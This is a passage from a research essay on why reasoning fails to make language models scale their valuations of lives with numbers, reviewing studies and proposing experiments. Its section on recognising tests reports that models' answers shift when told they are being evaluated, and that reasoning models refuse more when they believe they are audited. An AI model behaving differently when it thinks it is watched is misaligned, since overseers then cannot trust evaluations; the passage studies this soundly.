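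To decide between these views for scope sensitivity, researchers would need to estimate elasticities in several contexts, with and without reasoning. Suppose that reasoning raises a model's elasticity from 0.1 to 0.4 with a neutral prompt. If the elasticity with reasoning stays near 0.4 in news articles, school essays and aid decisions, while the elasticity without reasoning varies, there is good reason to treat 0.4 as the model's considered valuation. But if the elasticity with reasoning ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across those contexts, the neutral prompt is just another context, and the 0.4 measured there is a poor guide to how the model will value lives in the others.

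## Why might reasoning fail to produce multiplication?

In Raiyan's donation experiments, the scope elasticity stayed near zero even when models were prompted to think about lives saved per dollar. This could have several explanations, and more than one may be true, so each needs its own test.

### Reasoning that builds on its opening

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Raiyan suggests that this is why the step-by-step prompt widened the gap between gifts to one child and gifts to millions. If the first sentence is about the child's hunger, later ones tend to stay consistent with it, and the model builds a longer case for the child without comparing her with anyone else. Raiyan calls this "autoregressive emotional scaffolding" and notes that nobody has yet checked this explanation against the reasoning the models wrote.

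A study of shopping gives the idea some indirect support. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife, in about 140,000 trials. A short cue before the question suggested either a treat (for example, the user had just earned a small reward) or a routine purchase (for example, the user was buying for no special reason). Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat cue, on average more than twice as often.

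The cues seem to work by establishing whether a purchase is a treat or routine. They had the largest effect on products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities. Cues in earlier examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When the final question had no cue, models chose the premium version 74 per cent of the time if all eight examples had treat cues and 49 per cent if all eight had routine cues.

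Sun and colleagues then turned on thinking mode in four Qwen 3 models. It didn't reliably reduce the effect of the cues in any of them, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models. One pair of cues told the model to focus either on how the product would improve the user's experience or on how to complete the purchase. With thinking on, but not with it off, all four models responded to this pair as people do, giving less weight to price and more to quality after the cue about experience. Reasoning seems to have built on the prompt's framing instead of correcting for it.

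This experiment varied context and reasoning but not a number of lives. The thinking runs also used a higher temperature (0.6 instead of 0), which may have affected the choices. Responding more strongly to a cue isn't always a mistake, since an assistant that learns its user wants a treat has some reason to suggest the better knife.

An experimenter could test Raiyan's proposal by writing the first sentence of the reasoning, either about the child's situation or about the number of people in need, and letting the model continue. If the gifts were the same in both versions, the first sentence would not be determining how the model frames the decision. The experimenter could also interrupt the reasoning after each sentence and ask for an amount. If later steps reinforce the first, the gap between the gifts to the child and to the millions should grow as the reasoning continues. If the gap reached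 its full size after one sentence, that would count against reinforcement.

### Arithmetic without a reason to multiply

A model that reasons can easily multiply 1,000 by a value per life, but it first has to identify the question as one that calls for multiplication. Unlike a word problem about apples, which makes the operation clear, a question about hungry children gives no value per child and doesn't specify that total value should be proportional to the number of children.

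Models can multiply when the form of the question calls for it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the nine models whose ratings of separate sums had exponents below 0.4 also chose between a sure amount and a gamble over the same sums. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble in at least 94 per cent of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10 per cent of trials where it had the lower.

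The exponents from the ratings would have produced different choices. For example, a model prefers a half chance of £10 to £4 for certain only if its exponent exceeds ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 0.76. In many of the trials, the expected values of the two options were this close or closer, so a model with an exponent of 0.4 would have refused many gambles that these five models took. GPT-4o mini did worse than these five, taking the gamble more than half the time even when it had the lower expected value.

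The experiment varied the amounts of money but not the reasoning, so it can't show whether written steps helped. It does show that insensitive ratings don't mean a model can't multiply.

A large survey of models' values gives little sign that reasoning by itself leads models to the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, which might supply the missing premise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values from social psychology. Chain of thought raised the average score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. It had little effect on universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of all people, or on benevolence.

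Reasoning also changed how much the situation described in a prompt affected the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made models 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to descriptions of economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13 per cent more responsive to descriptions of risk. Their overall measure of responsiveness fell from 1.58 to 1.39, a drop of about 12 per cent, although they report it as 8 per cent. The study did not vary the quantity of any good, and answering a questionnaire is very different from valuing lives. Still, appeals for people in danger describe risk, and reasoning made models more responsive to descriptions of risk.

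An experimenter could test whether a missing premise is the obstacle by stating in some prompts that every life counts equally and that an outcome's value is the number of lives saved times the value of one life. The experiment would compare elasticities with and without this statement, and with and without reasoning. If the elasticity stayed low despite the statement, this explanation would fail. If it rose to 1, that would show only that the model can follow the rule, not that it values lives this way. The HarvestBench results give some reason to expect a rise, since reasoning made models spare far more animals when the instructions scored moral behaviour but had little effect when they didn't.

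### A compressed number line

Models may underestimate large numbers. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reviews evidence that people have one system for estimating quantities and another for exact calculation with symbols. People identify the larger of two numbers faster when comparing 1 and 9 than 1 and 2, and faster when comparing 1 and 2 than 8 and 9. This suggests a mental number line on which larger numbers are spaced more closely, roughly logarithmically. If a model had such a line and read values directly from it, 1,000 lives would be only three times as far from one life as 10 lives are.

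In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for this pattern inside six models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it repeated numbers, reduced the activity to positions on a single line, and estimated how fast the gaps between successive powers of ten grow. Each gap would be 10 times the one before on a linear scale, and the same size (a growth factor of 1) on a logarithmic scale. The estimates ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic.

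But the result depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead looked for the line that best predicts the numbers, the growth factor ranged from 1.15 to about 15. With the first method, Llama 3.1 8B barely kept the numbers in order. In another model, Pythia, random strings of letters gave almost the same factor as numbers (0.53 and 0.54), so some of the pattern may come from text length.

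Later work supports the logarithmic pattern but casts doubt on its role. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between models' internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one in every layer of the main analysis. Where the pattern was strongest in Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the linear scale. Some researchers had found linear representations, and Cacioli's explanation is that a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight.

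Cacioli also tested whether Llama uses this representation to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", by shifting the model's internal state along the direction that tracks magnitude. In an early layer, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. The model therefore didn't seem to compare numbers in the layer with the clearest logarithmic pattern, although it may use that layer in ways this test can't detect.

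Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it uses. They trained simple predictors on the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the predictors could tell which of two numbers was larger more than 90 per cent of the time. The models themselves were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time when asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was right 94 per cent of the time. Yuchi and colleagues point out that their predictors can show what information a model represents but not how the model uses it.

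None of these studies varied reasoning or asked a model to value anything. They also don't show that a model with a compressed number line must have compressed values, since people multiplied with slide rules, which have logarithmic scales. The compression would matter only if a model took its values directly from that number line, which is more plausible when it answers immediately than when it writes out a calculation first. The gambles are evidence against a general limitation, as are the nearly linear ratings two of the same models gave when shown all the sums together.

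A simple comparison could rule out the number line as the obstacle. An experimenter could ask a model for direct answers about the cost of 10 and 1,000 doses of a vaccine, without giving a price, and about the value of saving 10 and 1,000 people. The model would have to supply its own value per unit in both cases. If its answer for the cost rose a hundredfold and its answer for the value of the lives hardly rose, the model could use the size of the numbers but did not apply it to lives.

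### Training that rewards warmth

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These people may prefer answers that are warm towards a described child. The model could then learn to write sympathetic reasoning as well as sympathetic answers, and asking it to reason would give it more room to express sympathy.

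Raiyan's main evidence for this comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3 70B, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model that also had the further training. The prompts had no instruction to reason.

| Llama 3 70B | Gift to one child | Gift to millions | Difference | Cohen's d | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
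| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 | −0.01 |

The effect size (d) nearly tripled, mostly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The difference in dollars grew by only 13 cents. The tuned model gave nearly $2 more than the base model in both cases, and its elasticity was slightly closer to zero. It gave the child the $5 maximum, which may have hidden a larger preference for her. Still, the comparison is better evidence that further training made the model more generous than that it made the model less sensitive to number.

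The 8B versions can't settle the question, because the tuned one gave $5 every time and the base one often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan also acknowledges that base and tuned models may differ in their training data and in the other aims of the further training, so even a clear difference between them could have causes other than a preference for warmth.

A base model can be very insensitive to quantity without preference training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave ratings of sums of money that had an exponent of about 0.07, well within the range for the models with further training. These data came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, and they concern money, not people in need. In Samway and colleagues' self-driving car dilemmas, preference training made two models save the larger group more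 often.

A proper test would start from one base model and train two copies on the same prompts. In one copy's training data, the preferred answer in each pair would be the one that is warmer towards the individuals described. In the other's, both answers would be equally warm and would differ in some unrelated way, such as clarity. If the two copies had the same elasticity, both with and without reasoning, rewarding warmth would not explain the insensitivity.

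### Recognising the test

Reasoning can also appear to produce multiplication when a model has only recognised a famous experiment. Rokia's story and the trolley problem appear in many textbooks and articles, and a model that reasons first has more chance to recognise them. It might then give the textbook answer, which in Rokia's case is not to favour her over the millions. That would close the gap between Rokia and the millions without any multiplication, and the improvement might disappear in an unfamiliar case.

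*Value Leakage* (2026) shows how much awareness of a test can change a model's answer. It measures how far models' own values bias their answers in a task called Donation Bet. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high reasoning settings. Without the note, most models' reasoning showed little or no sign that they suspected a test, but the researchers could read only summaries of closed models' reasoning, which may leave such suspicions out. The study did not vary the number of people in need.

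An explicit note can show how awareness affects a model's behaviour, but not how often awareness arises unprompted. The note may also have worked as an instruction to be careful. Recognition doesn't always improve behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in AI agents, cites evidence that reasoning models refuse more requests when they think someone is auditing them but comply more when they think the situation is hypothetical.

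Recognition was not the main influence in Raiyan's experiments, where models could define the identifiable victim effect and still favoured the child. But it could explain some of the apparent success of the utilitarian prompt.

An experimenter could check this by writing new appeals with the same structure, such as one about a named farmer whose well has failed and another with regional statistics on failed wells. If reasoning changed the gifts as much in these appeals as in the Rokia letters, recognition would not explain its effect. If reasoning changed the gifts only in the Rokia letters, the result would be weak evidence of how the model values people in other contexts.

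### When a model multiplies but does not give more

Even a chain of thought that multiplies correctly can end in a donation that ignores quantity. Suppose a model has advised a family to give $50 to a programme that will save 10 people, and the family then asks about another that will save 1,000. The following reasoning is invented:

> The first programme saves 10 people and this one saves 1,000. Every life counts equally, so this outcome is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 times as good. A hundred times $50 is $5,000. The family can't afford that, and $50 will pay for about the same amount of help in either programme. I'll suggest $50 again.

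The suggested donation does not change with quantity (a scope elasticity of 0), although the reasoning treats the value of the outcomes as linear in quantity. If $50 pays for the same amount of help in both programmes, advising the same donation to each is not an error.

However, what $50 would pay for was not specified in the question. If the family's gift instead decided whether the whole programme went ahead, their budget would be a reason to give less than $5,000, but not to stay at $50. An experimenter could specify in the prompt that the programme depends on the gift and that the family can easily afford $5,000. If the model still suggested $50, neither of its stated reasons could justify the advice, and the donation would be scope insensitive even though the model had multiplied correctly.
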